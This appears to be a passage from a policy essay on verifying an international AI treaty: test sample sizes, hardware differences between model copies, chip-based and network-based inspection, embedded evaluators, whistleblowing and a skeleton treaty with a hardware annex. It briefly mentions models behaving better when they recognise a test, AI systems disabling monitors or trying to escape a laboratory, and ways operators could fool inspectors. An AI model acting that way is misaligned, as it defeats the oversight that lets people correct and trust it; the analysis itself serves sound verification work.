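All three clauses assume that someone can copy a model from one machine to another, which some proposed hardware would not allow. According to *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024), chips that compute with their own physics instead of imitating it digitally should use much less energy, but small manufacturing differences would affect their results. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton calls this mortal computation. The parameter values that such a device learns "are only useful for that specific hardware instance" (quoted in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, 2024), so they are lost when the device breaks.

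Nanowire networks are an extreme example. Rager and Webster describe how engineers make one by placing a drop of liquid containing tiny wires on an insulating surface. The wires settle into a different arrangement each time, and electrical signals can later strengthen, weaken or rewire the connections. Such a network has no file of weights for an inspector to examine. A second device with the same training would have different wiring and might behave differently.

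The weights clause therefore has nothing to apply to, and the tolerance clause has no approved original. The configuration clause still works, but every device is its own configuration and would need its own test. Testing 10,000 devices with 30,000 tasks each would take 300 million tasks. Inspectors could instead test a random sample from each production batch. If all 299 devices in a sample passed, inspectors could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the batch would fail. That may be good enough for toys, but if each device were as capable as a frontier model, one dangerous device in 200 could be too many.

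The test results would also go out of date. The EU's definition of AI allows for systems that learn after deployment, and the European Commission accepts that such a system may later respond differently to the same input. Wright and colleagues add that heat and radiation could gradually change an analogue device. They suggest regular inspections like those for cars, but concede that nobody yet knows which faults to look for.

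They also see a possible advantage in having the manufacturer permanently fix most of a device's connections. The device could then learn little once in use, so regulators could concentrate on each new generation before its release. It would also be harder to tamper with.

This is mostly a future problem. Rager and Webster report that nanowire networks have mainly short-term memory, and they knew of no method for training one purely by changing its wiring. The trillion-parameter devices that Wright and colleagues propose do not exist. A treaty could reasonably be written for digital models now, with room left for devices like these.

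### What the tests would cost

The limit of one in 10,000 looks simple, but showing that a model meets it takes a lot of testing. If a model commits a forbidden act in a fraction *p* of tasks, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent tasks is

(1 − p)^n

If a model's failure rate is exactly at the limit of 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing no failures in about 30,000 tasks is 5 percent. So inspectors who see none can be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below the limit. This holds only if the tasks resemble real use and the model doesn't behave better because it recognises a test.

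Comparing two configurations is also expensive. To have an 80 percent chance of telling a rate of 0.1 percent from one of 0.2 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level, inspectors need

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.001 × 0.999 + 0.002 × 0.998) / 0.001²

or about 23,500 tasks for each configuration.

A large provider could easily have dozens of configurations. Four families of chip, three number formats, three serving programs and two token limits make 72, a modest count given that one survey cited by Verma catalogued 200 serving programs. At 30,000 tasks per configuration, testing them all would take 2.16 million tasks. If each task took ten minutes, a thousand copies of the model working at once would need 15 days. If the provider updated its software every month and had to repeat the tests each time, the yearly total would be about 26 million tasks, which would keep the same thousand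 copies busy for half the year.

People would have to check some of the results, because automatic scoring makes mistakes, as it did in Kadadekar's study of batching. If the scoring software flagged 1 percent of the 2.16 million tasks, and each took a person ten minutes to read, a single round would take 3,600 hours, or roughly two years of one person's work. A frontier laboratory could afford this, but a university that runs an open-weight model on its own machines could not.

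Even safe models would often fail the test. A model with a true failure rate of one in 100,000, ten times better than the limit, has a 74 percent chance of completing 30,000 tasks without a failure, but less than a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so in all 72 configurations. It would need a failure rate of about one in ten million to have an 80 percent chance of passing in all of them. The annex could allow one failure per configuration if it also raised the number of tasks to about 47,400, but testing would then cost over 50 percent more.

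Inspectors could save money by spreading 30,000 tasks across all 72 configurations, about 417 for each. If no failures occurred, the average failure rate would very probably be below the limit, but one configuration could still exceed it. If that configuration broke the rules in one task in 1,000, ten times the limit, its 417 tasks would include a failure only about a third of the time.

### Is a tolerance any cheaper?

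The tolerance clause is supposed to avoid most of this testing, but somebody has to show that the behaviour has not shifted. Failing to find a difference is not enough, because a small test will rarely find one. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, recommends stating the largest acceptable difference in advance and then testing whether the real one is smaller. The number of tasks this requires is about

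n = 6.18 × d / m²

Here *m* is the tolerance, and *d* is the share of tasks on which the two versions get different results. The formula gives an 80 percent chance of success if the versions are in fact equally good.

For common behaviours, comparing a copy with its original takes a manageable number of tests. If the two gave different verdicts on 5 percent of harmful requests, about 3,100 requests could show that their refusal rates were within one percentage point of each other. Halving the tolerance would quadruple the number of requests. But the draft clause has a tolerance of one in 10,000. If both versions broke the rules at that rate, and never on the same task, *d* would be 0.0002 and the comparison would take about 124,000 tasks, four times as many as testing the copy against the limit.

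A tolerance therefore saves money only when it applies to a common, easily measured behaviour that inspectors use as a warning sign for rarer ones. A clause could require the full 30,000-task test for any new configuration whose refusal rate moves by more than one percentage point. But nobody has shown that refusal rates reliably predict rare acts such as disabling a monitor.

Drafters would also have to specify which version inspectors compare each update with. Suppose a provider makes five updates, each of which raises the rate by slightly less than the tolerance. If inspectors compare each version with the one before, all five pass, although the total shift is nearly five times what the clause allows. Inspectors should instead compare each update with the version that took the full test. They also need to compare individual answers, not just averages. Singh examined 1,707 comparisons between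 compressed models and their originals, and 145 showed no difference in overall accuracy. In 128 of those, the two versions still got different questions right.

Singh checked 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, and none had stated a numerical tolerance in advance.

### Does the medium matter?

The drafting problem reflects a philosophical dispute about whether what a system does can be separated from what it is made of. One view is that only function matters. John Haugeland argued in the 1980s that a formal system is the same whatever embodies it, much as a chess game is the same with wooden pieces or on a screen. Gualtiero Piccinini extends this to brains, partly because artificial neural networks have been good models of the visual system. Zoe Drayson accepts that the physical properties of nerve tissue affect how a brain processes information, but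 holds that to compute is still to carry out a formal system, which doesn't depend on any particular material.

Chirimuuta, in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, thinks the question of what is possible in principle has distracted philosophers from what is feasible. On this account, a system is independent of its medium in practice only if it has a formal description that accounts for everything the system is known to do and that people could implement in a fundamentally different material with the resources they could reasonably have.

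Chirimuuta argues that brains probably fail this test because evolution had to make them energy-efficient. A material can carry more information if a code uses its particular properties. Someone who signals by raising or lowering an arm sends one bit at a time, but could send much more by holding it at different angles. But a code based on arm angles is hard to transfer to something else, such as a candle. Digital computers give up this efficiency so that their material doesn't matter, and even use energy to run fans that stop heat from disturbing the calculation. Chirimuuta concludes that human-like general intelligence on digital hardware is not feasible.

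Neuroscientists do not yet know how much molecular detail a brain needs, as Chirimuuta acknowledges. The conclusion also applies only to machines that match the full range of human abilities, including consciousness and understanding, and leaves room for digital systems with an "alien" kind of intelligence. An AI system does not have to think like a person to break into a computer network, so the argument gives no reason to worry less about the dangers that a treaty would address.

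It also doesn't imply that a model will behave differently on NVIDIA and Huawei chips. Chirimuuta counts ordinary digital computers as independent of their medium in practice, and "fundamentally different" here means something like the difference between silicon and living cells. The differences between chips come from rounding and software, and engineers can often reduce them. A footnote allows that today's deep learning may depend on its medium in another sense, because it is feasible only on specialised hardware. Limits on hardware rely on this second kind of dependence.

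A neutral treaty doesn't have to settle whether alignment behaviour depends on hardware, as long as it requires tests of what each running system does. The European Commission's guidelines stay neutral by counting quantum computers as machines, and even biological systems if they can compute. The weights and tolerance clauses, however, assume that a copy behaves like its original. That is a fair starting assumption for digital models, but it is false for devices like nanowire networks. A treaty could therefore presume that a digital copy behaves like its approved original, let inspectors rebut the presumption with test results, and not apply it to devices that nobody can copy.

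### Could the duty fall on the deployer instead?

Another approach is to make the operator of an AI system responsible for what it does. If the system disabled a monitor, the operator would be liable whether the cause was the weights, the chip or a software update. Courts can already reason this way. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which the developers of the chatbot app AlienChat were convicted over obscene material. The court blamed the developers rather than the underlying model because components they had added led the model to produce the material.

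This makes it easier to assign blame but doesn't remove the need for a definition. The EU's AI Act, as *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) quotes it, defines a deployer as a person or body "using an AI system under its authority". A court would still have to decide what the AI system was. The definition also excludes personal, non-professional use, so someone running a 4-bit copy at home as a hobby would have no duties as a deployer.

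It can also be hard to tell who the deployer is. Suppose a bank uses a model through a cloud company, which moves the bank's requests to different chips overnight. The bank uses the system, but the cloud company controls the hardware. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) notes that a hosted service can switch number formats or low-level software between periods. A customer might find through testing that the answers no longer match the original, but can't prove from the text alone which component changed. The legal scholars Veale and Borgesius argue that the AI Act's division between providers and deployers fits such shared responsibility poorly, according to *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* (2026).

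*Governance-as-Code* (2026) explains that under the AI Act, a deployer who substantially modifies a model can become its provider and take on a provider's heavier duties. Lawyers could argue about whether quantising a model is a substantial modification, which is the same problem as with the 4-bit copy.

The bigger difficulty is that liability applies only after something has gone wrong. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes instead to require a certificate for each high-risk deployment, as airlines need certificates of airworthiness. The deployer would then have a clear duty to hold a valid certificate. But the certifying body would need to know which changes of chip, number format or software invalidate the certificate, so the annex would still need a configuration clause or a tolerance.

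## Can compliance be checked without counting chips?

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. According to War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative*, both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept. The two sides also disagreed about other things, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

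Two rival governments may each be willing to limit AI if the other does, but neither wants to do so alone. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people fail to cooperate even though both would gain from it. If each government can see what the other is doing, they may be able to make a deal that both already wanted.

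### Why software is harder to inspect than missiles

From 1988 to 2001, under a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors watched the gates of a missile plant at Votkinsk in Russia and measured what came out. Banned missiles were too big to leave unnoticed. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, stored at 16 bits each, take up 2 terabytes. They fit on a portable drive, and a 10-gigabit connection could send a copy abroad in 27 minutes. The original would remain, so inspectors would find nothing missing.

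Weights are also easy to hide, because an encrypted file looks like random numbers, and nobody can prove that they have deleted every copy. An operator can load different weights hours after passing an inspection. Inspectors would also learn little from reading the weights. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* notes that the techniques for understanding a model's inner workings are not yet good enough to verify those workings to anyone else.

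States can develop and stockpile cyberweapons in secret, so Harack and colleagues consider robust agreements against creating them infeasible. Frontier AI is easier to control in one respect, because training it takes a lot of equipment.

### Checking a compute limit

Suppose a treaty bans training above 10²⁵ FLOP without permission. Each government would declare its data centres and the serial numbers of their chips, and inspectors would compare the lists with the chips in the racks. Other governments could use satellite images, electricity records and infrared images of waste heat to look for undeclared sites.

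Inspectors could also check a chip's location from a distance. A trusted server sends the chip a question that only its secret key can answer, and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip's distance *d* from the server is limited by

d ≤ c × t / 2

where *c* is the speed of light and *t* is the time for the round trip. A chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Its owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make the chip seem closer without moving its key to another device. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

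Power meters would show roughly how much computing a site was doing, but not whether it was training AI. Training the language model BLOOM used an average of about 150 kilowatts, and a climate simulation could use as much. Small sites are harder to find this way. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, so the sixteen that the MIRI draft would allow in an undeclared cluster need up to about 11 kilowatts before cooling, about as much as a home electric-car charger.

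Even software that detects AI training with 95 percent accuracy would give inspectors many false alarms to check. If ten of a data centre's 10,000 monthly jobs were secret training runs, the software would flag nine or ten of them, along with about 500 other jobs. Ansari found no published study of how often detection based on power alone raises false alarms.

Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips had computed. The H100 already counts its own operations, but the counters are meant for finding faults, and the chip's owner could tamper with them. Even an accurate count may leave some of the chips' capacity unexplained. A thousand H100s can perform at most about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations in 30 days. If the developer's records account for only 10²⁴, the chips may have spent the rest of the time waiting for data, which is normal, or working on a secret second run. To rule out a secret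 run, inspectors need reliable evidence that the chips were idle.

### Checking a limit on behaviour

Suppose the treaty bans models that commit forbidden acts more often than an agreed rate. Apart from the cost of testing, inspectors would need access to the model, and its developer won't want to hand over the weights. The inspectors will also want to keep their tests secret, because the developer could train the model to pass them.

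Confidential computing, a feature of some recent chips, can help with this by keeping data secret even from the machine's owner. The two sides inspect the testing program together, then supply the weights and the test questions in encrypted form. They learn the model's results but not each other's secrets. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says recent chips already allow some checks of this kind but are unlikely to withstand every attack a state could make.

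In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of control over AI, says that test results may not reveal much about how a model behaves elsewhere. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford University, adds that results vary for more reasons when testers evaluate a complete system or a group of agents rather than a single model.

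Inspectors must also confirm that the deployed model is the one they tested. They can compare the two files with a cryptographic hash, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string. Changing one bit of one weight produces a completely different string, and nobody can work out the weights from the string. But if the operator's software calculates the hash, it can report the approved string even if a different model is running.

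NVIDIA builds a secret key into each H100 chip during manufacture. The chip checks its start-up software, then uses the key to sign a report about the software it is running. A treaty that relied on these reports would depend on a key inside one company's product, even if the treaty never mentioned chips.

An inspector could check compliance without examining the hardware by sending questions to the running service and comparing its answers with those of the model that was tested and approved. But an operator who recognised the inspector's questions could send them to that model and everyone else's to a different one.

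Hashes are also too strict for some treaty clauses. They suit a rule that every configuration must pass its own test, because any change to the weights produces a new hash. A rule that allows small changes in behaviour is harder to check, because a 4-bit copy of a model has a different hash from the original whether it behaves the same or much worse. The hash of the weights also doesn't cover the instructions, tools and time limits, so the signed report would have to include them, and the operator would need a new report after every update.

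Harack and colleagues describe a way to watch for changes without relying on the AI chips. Inspectors would put their own hardware on the data centre's network, where it would make a cryptographic commitment to all the data passing through. A commitment is a short string, like a hash, that later lets inspectors confirm they are seeing the original data. The developer would send the data itself, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that the parties had built and guarded together. Inspectors could run secret tests on it there. The network hardware could work with any maker's chips, as long as all the data passed through it in digital form.

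However, these methods cover only the machines that inspectors know about. A government could run an approved model on those machines and a banned one at a secret site. To look for secret sites, inspectors need the same kind of chip inventory that a compute limit requires, but in more detail, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

### How ready is the hardware?

Harack and colleagues conclude that other states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today, but could after five years of serious effort. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, including that developers can train large models across many small sites and that algorithms improve quickly. For AI in weapons, they expect only limited verification even after five years.

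These schemes mostly assume specialised AI chips in data centres. One relies on confidential computing in the newest chips. The other uses network hardware and is less mature, but it doesn't require redesigning AI chips. Adding features to AI chips would take years and might need help from NVIDIA and Huawei. Nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so a rival would have to trust its maker that it contained nothing undisclosed. The network hardware can use older, simpler chips that the parties could make together, perhaps within several months.

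Experts disagree widely about how hard it would be to verify compliance through hardware. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". The options it lists include confidential computing on recent chips, and power and bandwidth meters for existing data centres. The meters don't depend on a particular make of chip, but they can't show what a chip is computing.

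Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy rates 20 methods by how close they are to use. The table lists nine of them and the hardware each needs.

| Method | Ansari's rating | Hardware it presupposes |
|---|---|---|
| Site visits | Usable now | Any chips at a known site |
| Power monitoring | Usable now for rough detection | Any site that uses a lot of power |
| Chip registry | Near-term | Chips from a few known factories |
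| Location checks by timed reply | Near-term | Chips with a protected key, such as the H100 |
| Signed reports of what ran | Needs research | AI chips with confidential computing |
| Operation counts on the chip | Needs research | New chips, or old ones with safer counters |
| Proof of how a model was trained | Needs research | Chips that save and hash weights |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | Needs research | AI chips sealed in with a second processor |
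| Joint approval of training runs | Speculative | Chips that need several governments' permission to start |

The methods that would reveal the most to a rival government about what the chips are doing are mostly the least mature. Signed reports, for example, have a problem with scale because confidential computing on the H100 does not cover jobs spread over several chips, although NVIDIA has said a later generation would. Similar protections in Intel's processors have repeatedly had security holes.

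Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, are the most ambitious of the designs that Ansari says need research. A tamper-proof enclosure holds the AI chip and a "guarantee processor", which monitors all instructions and data going in or out. The processor can count operations, record hashes of the training data and stop the chip when its licence expires. If someone breaks into the enclosure, it erases its secrets and can permanently disable the chip.

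FlexHEG could work with more than one maker's chips, but chips already in data centres would need to be enclosed or replaced. Its designers are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security and say that reaching a high standard could take several years. Ansari points out that nobody has published how much the chip would slow down if all its data had to pass through one processor.

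The delay could be a serious problem. Ansari cites an estimate that chip-based methods would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough, or at least five and a half years in total. If algorithms kept improving at the sixfold yearly rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of about 19,000 in five and a half years, and few methods designed to find today's training runs would find one that small.

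Ansari suggests aiming for hardware that reveals tampering, rather than hardware that nobody can break. The International Atomic Energy Agency does something similar when it seals nuclear material. The seals don't stop theft, but inspectors can see if one has been broken. This is a more realistic standard for AI chips too, provided that inspectors come often enough to find broken seals in time.

### Running the computation again

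A commitment shows that a developer has not altered its records since making them, but not that they were true to begin with. To check that, inspectors can repeat some of the work. In the training scheme that Ansari describes, the developer regularly saves the weights and records which data it trains on next. Inspectors randomly choose some intervals between saves and repeat the training to see whether they reach the next set of weights.

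If 1 percent of a run's intervals are false, checking about 300 at random gives inspectors a 95 percent chance of finding a false one. If the run had 10,000 intervals, that would be 3 percent of the work. But for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, 3 percent is 3 × 10²⁴ operations, which would take a thousand H100s 35 days at full speed.

If the inspectors use the same kind of chip as the developer, and software that fixes the order of every addition, they should get exactly the same weights, which they can check by comparing two hashes. With different chips, rounding differences would change the hashes even if the developer was honest.

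Inspectors could accept any result close enough to the developer's, but it is hard to decide how close is enough. A wide margin would let a dishonest developer hide small changes, while a narrow one would fail honest developers. Small differences can also grow, because each training step starts from the weights that the last step produced. Saving the weights more often leaves less time for differences to grow, but it requires more storage. Saving a trillion-parameter model 10,000 times would take 20 petabytes for the weights alone.

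A model's answers are easier to check than its training. For each token in a recorded answer, inspectors can run the approved weights on the recorded text before it and see whether they produce the same token. A mismatch at one token doesn't affect later checks, because each check starts from the recorded text.

Based on a rough figure from Cooper and colleagues' measurements, changing the chip would alter about 0.3 percent of tokens, or six in a 2,000-token answer, even if the operator ran the model it claims to run. A very different model would produce many more mismatches. If the service chose tokens at random, it would also need to record the random numbers it used. But an operator who switched models for one request in 100,000 would probably escape a check of a few thousand answers.

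The simplest way to avoid rounding differences is to repeat the work on the same kind of chip. A neutral data centre might then need NVIDIA, Google, Amazon and Huawei chips, and new ones whenever a developer upgraded. Each government would also have to trust results from chips its rival had made. The alternative, software that gives identical results on every chip, does not yet work across manufacturers. Repeating the computation elsewhere would be impossible for an analogue device whose wiring is unique.

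### Evaluators inside the company

Some rules concern things that chips don't record. A power meter can't show whether a company waited 60 days before using a new model for its own research, or whether a project it called safety work was really about safety. A person inside the company might be able to find out.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing access, similar to an employee's, to check its safety practices and report incidents. He called this the key step in making any commitment to slow down verifiable. The idea comes partly from bank regulators, who sometimes place supervisors inside the banks they oversee.

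Anthropic gave this kind of access to six employees of METR in October 2026. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, they have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public.

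The independent evaluators at Anthropic do not get customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears architecture leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it may share details when there is a strong enough reason. A treaty inspector would often have such a reason, since it is hard to check how many operations a training run took without knowing the model's architecture. Mowshowitz, in thezvi, praises the commitment but thinks laboratories have not delivered the full employee-like access they promised.

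From August to October 2026, METR used internal data and staff interviews to study how quickly Anthropic was improving its models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that progress on well-defined tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If a treaty had limited Anthropic to 1.5 times its earlier pace, METR could not have said with confidence whether the company was complying.

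METR said that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most useful, so the public had to rely on METR's judgment more than it should. "We redacted a lot," McCandlish wrote in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that this made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. His argument is reasonable, but withholding evidence this way would make a treaty harder to verify, because a rival government would have to accept conclusions without seeing most of the evidence.

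Redaction isn't always this heavy. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. The project looked at the risk of AI agents misbehaving inside the companies. Companies may find it easier to publish evidence about dangerous behaviour than about how they make progress, which would favour a treaty that limits behaviour over one that limits speed.

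Evaluators also need to be independent. Companies currently choose their own evaluators and sometimes pay them. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will fund evaluation work by Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group. An international agency could avoid this conflict by choosing and paying the evaluators.

### Whistleblowers and incident reports

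Employees may know about violations that inspectors would never find. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists four routes to verification: whistleblower protection, audits, software and hardware. Harack and colleagues say methods based on people can start sooner than new hardware, but are too unreliable for a treaty to depend on them alone.

Whistleblowing is more likely to expose a large project than a small one. Suppose each person who knows about a secret project has a 0.3 percent chance of reporting it each year, independently of the others. If a thousand people know, the chance that at least one reports it in a given year is 95 percent. If only fifty know, the chance falls to 14 percent. AI could therefore make whistleblowing less effective by letting a smaller team do the work.

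Fear also makes people less likely to report, even in a country with a free press. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees that October. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. People in a secret military laboratory would have more reason to be afraid, because they would risk much more than their jobs.

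Audits of company records are less risky for employees, but the records may be wrong. Ansari notes that the EU, American and British approaches all relied on developers to report their own compute. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a system in which developers would notify a government or international body before training a highly capable model. Companies that rent out computing power would check for this notification before giving a developer access. The system would catch a developer that failed to notify only if it needed to rent chips.

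Incident reports are even cheaper, and they work regardless of what hardware the system ran on. They are most useful when both governments want to prevent an accident or avoid mistaking one for an attack. But they are weak evidence of compliance. If an AI system breaks into another company, the victim can report it too, but if a system tries and fails to escape from a secret laboratory, there may be no outside witnesses.

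### What could the United States and China accept?

Chinese regulators can already examine the training data and algorithms behind public AI services, the technology analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. Chinese guidance also calls for developers to check safety during training and recognises that models may deceive their evaluators. But no outside evaluator has a right to ongoing access inside a laboratory.

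In the United States, access is voluntary. Executives from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord in September 2026 that includes a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

Both governments could therefore plausibly accept inspectors from their own country, but they are much less likely to accept foreign ones. Anthropic withholds model architecture even from METR, so it is very unlikely to show it to Chinese officials. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes how Chinese authorities told users to remove Anthropic's models, citing security flaws that they said allowed American surveillance, while American officials moved towards blocking Chinese models.

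Verification through chips raises the same suspicions. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged security risks in the H20, including tracking and remote shut-off. NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors, but location checks, or licences that disable a chip when they expire, would deliberately add tracking or shut-off features. China would have more reason to accept equipment that both sides had designed and built, such as Harack and colleagues' network hardware, though American companies would worry that it might reveal information about their models.

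The two governments might accept a more modest agreement to warn each other. *Proving the Negative* considers one in which both would declare and monitor large training runs on covered chips but could still carry them out. This would reveal less than a full inspection of each model. But any improvement in monitoring could also reveal more secrets, and the leading country would have little reason to join if it expected its lead to become permanent. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that President Trump opposes slowing AI because he wants to keep America's lead. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place.

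Incident reporting has made the most progress. Amodei welcomed White House steps towards an incident hotline with China after the September 2026 summit. IFP, an American think tank, wants the US government to use the new dialogue to prepare verification measures too. The two governments could start by testing equipment together at a site with no secrets, where a failure would do little harm to either.

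## How could a treaty combine a general rule with a hardware annex?

Inspectors need figures they can check, but those figures go out of date while the danger they stand for remains. Koops found a similar trade-off in ordinary technology law, between wording that lasts and wording that tells people what the law requires today. Koops recommended writing rules at several levels, with abstract, open-ended rules above concrete ones, and having legislators evaluate the mix periodically. The right mix depends on the law's goal, how turbulent the technology is, how urgently people need certainty, and how much room there is for interpretation.

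AI technology changes quickly, which favours abstract rules in a treaty. But rival governments urgently need to know what they have agreed to, and they have no court that both would trust to interpret a vague text, which favours specific rules. That is a reason to include both a general rule and a hardware annex from the start.

### A skeleton treaty

A two-level treaty could have five working clauses. The numbers are placeholders.

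1. **Prohibition.** No Party shall develop or operate, or permit anyone to develop or operate, an AI system that people could not reliably stop or correct.
2. **Presumption.** Inspectors shall presume a breach of the prohibition when anyone trains a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP or operates a cluster of more than 1,000 H100-equivalents. (These figures are in the annex.)
3. **Rebuttal.** The Party concerned may rebut the presumption by showing inspectors that the work is harmless. The treaty's technical body must answer within 30 days.
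4. **Catch-all.** The technical body may extend the presumption to any system or machine that it has good reason to think equally dangerous, even if the annex figures do not cover it.
5. **Revision.** The technical body may change the annex immediately for 30 days. After that, a council of governments decides.

The figures in the annex determine who has the burden of proof, not which systems are forbidden. If a project's hardware exceeds them, the government must show that the work is harmless. Otherwise, inspectors must show that it is dangerous.

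The EU's AI Act already has most of these parts, including the presumption and the catch-all, though they lead to safety duties instead of a ban.

MIRI's draft treaty is closer to a ban but covers less. In the version by Scher and colleagues, unauthorised training above the limits is presumed to aim at superintelligence, and there is no provision for rebutting that presumption. A developer working on, for instance, self-driving vehicles or medical technology has to get an exemption beforehand. The draft's technical body can also pause a worrying training run, but only above 10²² FLOP, because the draft requires no oversight of smaller runs.

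### Three tests

| Event | Clause that responds | First response | Lasting response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training needs a tenth of the compute | Catch-all, then revision | Same day, once tests reveal it | Council decision after 30 days |
| A new chip that TPP can't describe | Catch-all | Same day, once inspectors know of it | Probably months, to agree on a unit |
| A large cluster said to do harmless work | Presumption, then rebuttal | Immediate | Up to 30 days |

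Suppose a laboratory finds a training method that is ten times more efficient, so a model that used to need 10²⁵ FLOP now needs only 10²⁴. The prohibition would still cover the model but the presumption would not, so inspectors would have to prove that the model is dangerous. Large gains do happen. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2.

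Once the technical body knew about the method, the catch-all could restore the presumption within a day, but finding out would take longer. The MIRI draft addresses this by providing for tests of models trained in a monitored band below its ban, which show how capable a model can be at a given level of compute. The skeleton needs something similar, such as a duty to report every run above 10²³ FLOP. Inspectors who tested the new model would see that it performed like one trained with ten times as much compute, and the technical body could lower the training figure to 10²⁴ FLOP.

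It would have to lower the cluster figure too. A thousand H100s at full speed take 117 days to perform 10²⁵ operations. With the new method, a hundred could produce an equally capable model in the same time. But every laboratory in the world would learn from a sudden tenfold cut that a tenfold gain was possible.

If the laboratory kept the method secret and didn't report the run, neither the catch-all nor the revision clause would help until a whistleblower or an intelligence agency found out.

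Next, suppose a company builds a large cluster of analogue chips. The annex gives no way to count them, because TPP depends on bit length and analogue chips have none. The technical body could use the catch-all as soon as it learned of the cluster, then look for a unit that suits such chips.

One possibility is to rate a machine by how long it takes to do a standard job. If a cluster of 1,000 H100s takes a day to train an agreed small model to an agreed score, a machine that does it in half a day counts as 2,000 H100-equivalents, however it works inside. The owner would have an incentive to program the machine badly during the test, so the presumption should stay in force until inspectors are satisfied with the rating. That would also give the owner a reason to cooperate quickly.

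If a designation under the catch-all needs the council's approval to continue past day 30, and the company's government has a veto on the council, that government can let the designation lapse. The skeleton works in this case only if a designation stays in force until the council votes to lift it.

Suppose a government operates 5,000 H100s and tells inspectors that it uses them only to forecast the weather. The presumption applies immediately, and the government can rebut it only by opening the cluster to inspection.

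The AI Act has a procedure for claims like this. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the capability condition, or of learning that it will. The provider may then argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission rejects arguments that are not "sufficiently substantiated". The article sets no deadline for the Commission's answer.

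A treaty that bans things has to say whether chips may keep running while a decision is pending. If all 5,000 ran at full speed for 30 days, they could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, enough to finish a training run above the limit before the decision came. Switching them all off would be safe, but each idle month would waste $2.6 million of hardware, assuming the chips last five years and cost about $156 million in total at the price Scher and colleagues give for 2025. A compromise would be to leave 1,000 running, the number the annex allows without question. In a month, those could perform only about a quarter of the operations needed to reach the limit.

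The two versions of the MIRI draft differ on whether a training run in the monitored band can go ahead without explicit approval. The model text from If Anyone Builds It allows it if the agency hasn't replied after 30 days, though the agency may extend the period. The November paper requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, either of whom may withhold it. Requiring approval is safer, but it would let one country's inspector hold up the other country's medical research for no good reason. Giving inspectors a deadline and requiring them to explain their decisions would reduce that risk.

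### Who may change the annex?

In the November version of MIRI's draft, the United States and China are the first members of the Executive Council, and each can veto the technical body's decisions. An emergency change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Scher and colleagues argue that requiring consensus protects the agreement from short-term pressure to relax its limits.

That would be right if the limits kept their strength. But if efficiency improves sixfold a year, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated in 2025, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP that stays the same for a year ends up permitting models that would have needed 6 × 10²⁴ at the start. A government that wants a weaker treaty doesn't have to propose anything. It only has to veto the updates. (The draft's restrictions on research are meant to slow this decline, but its drafters expect some progress to continue.)

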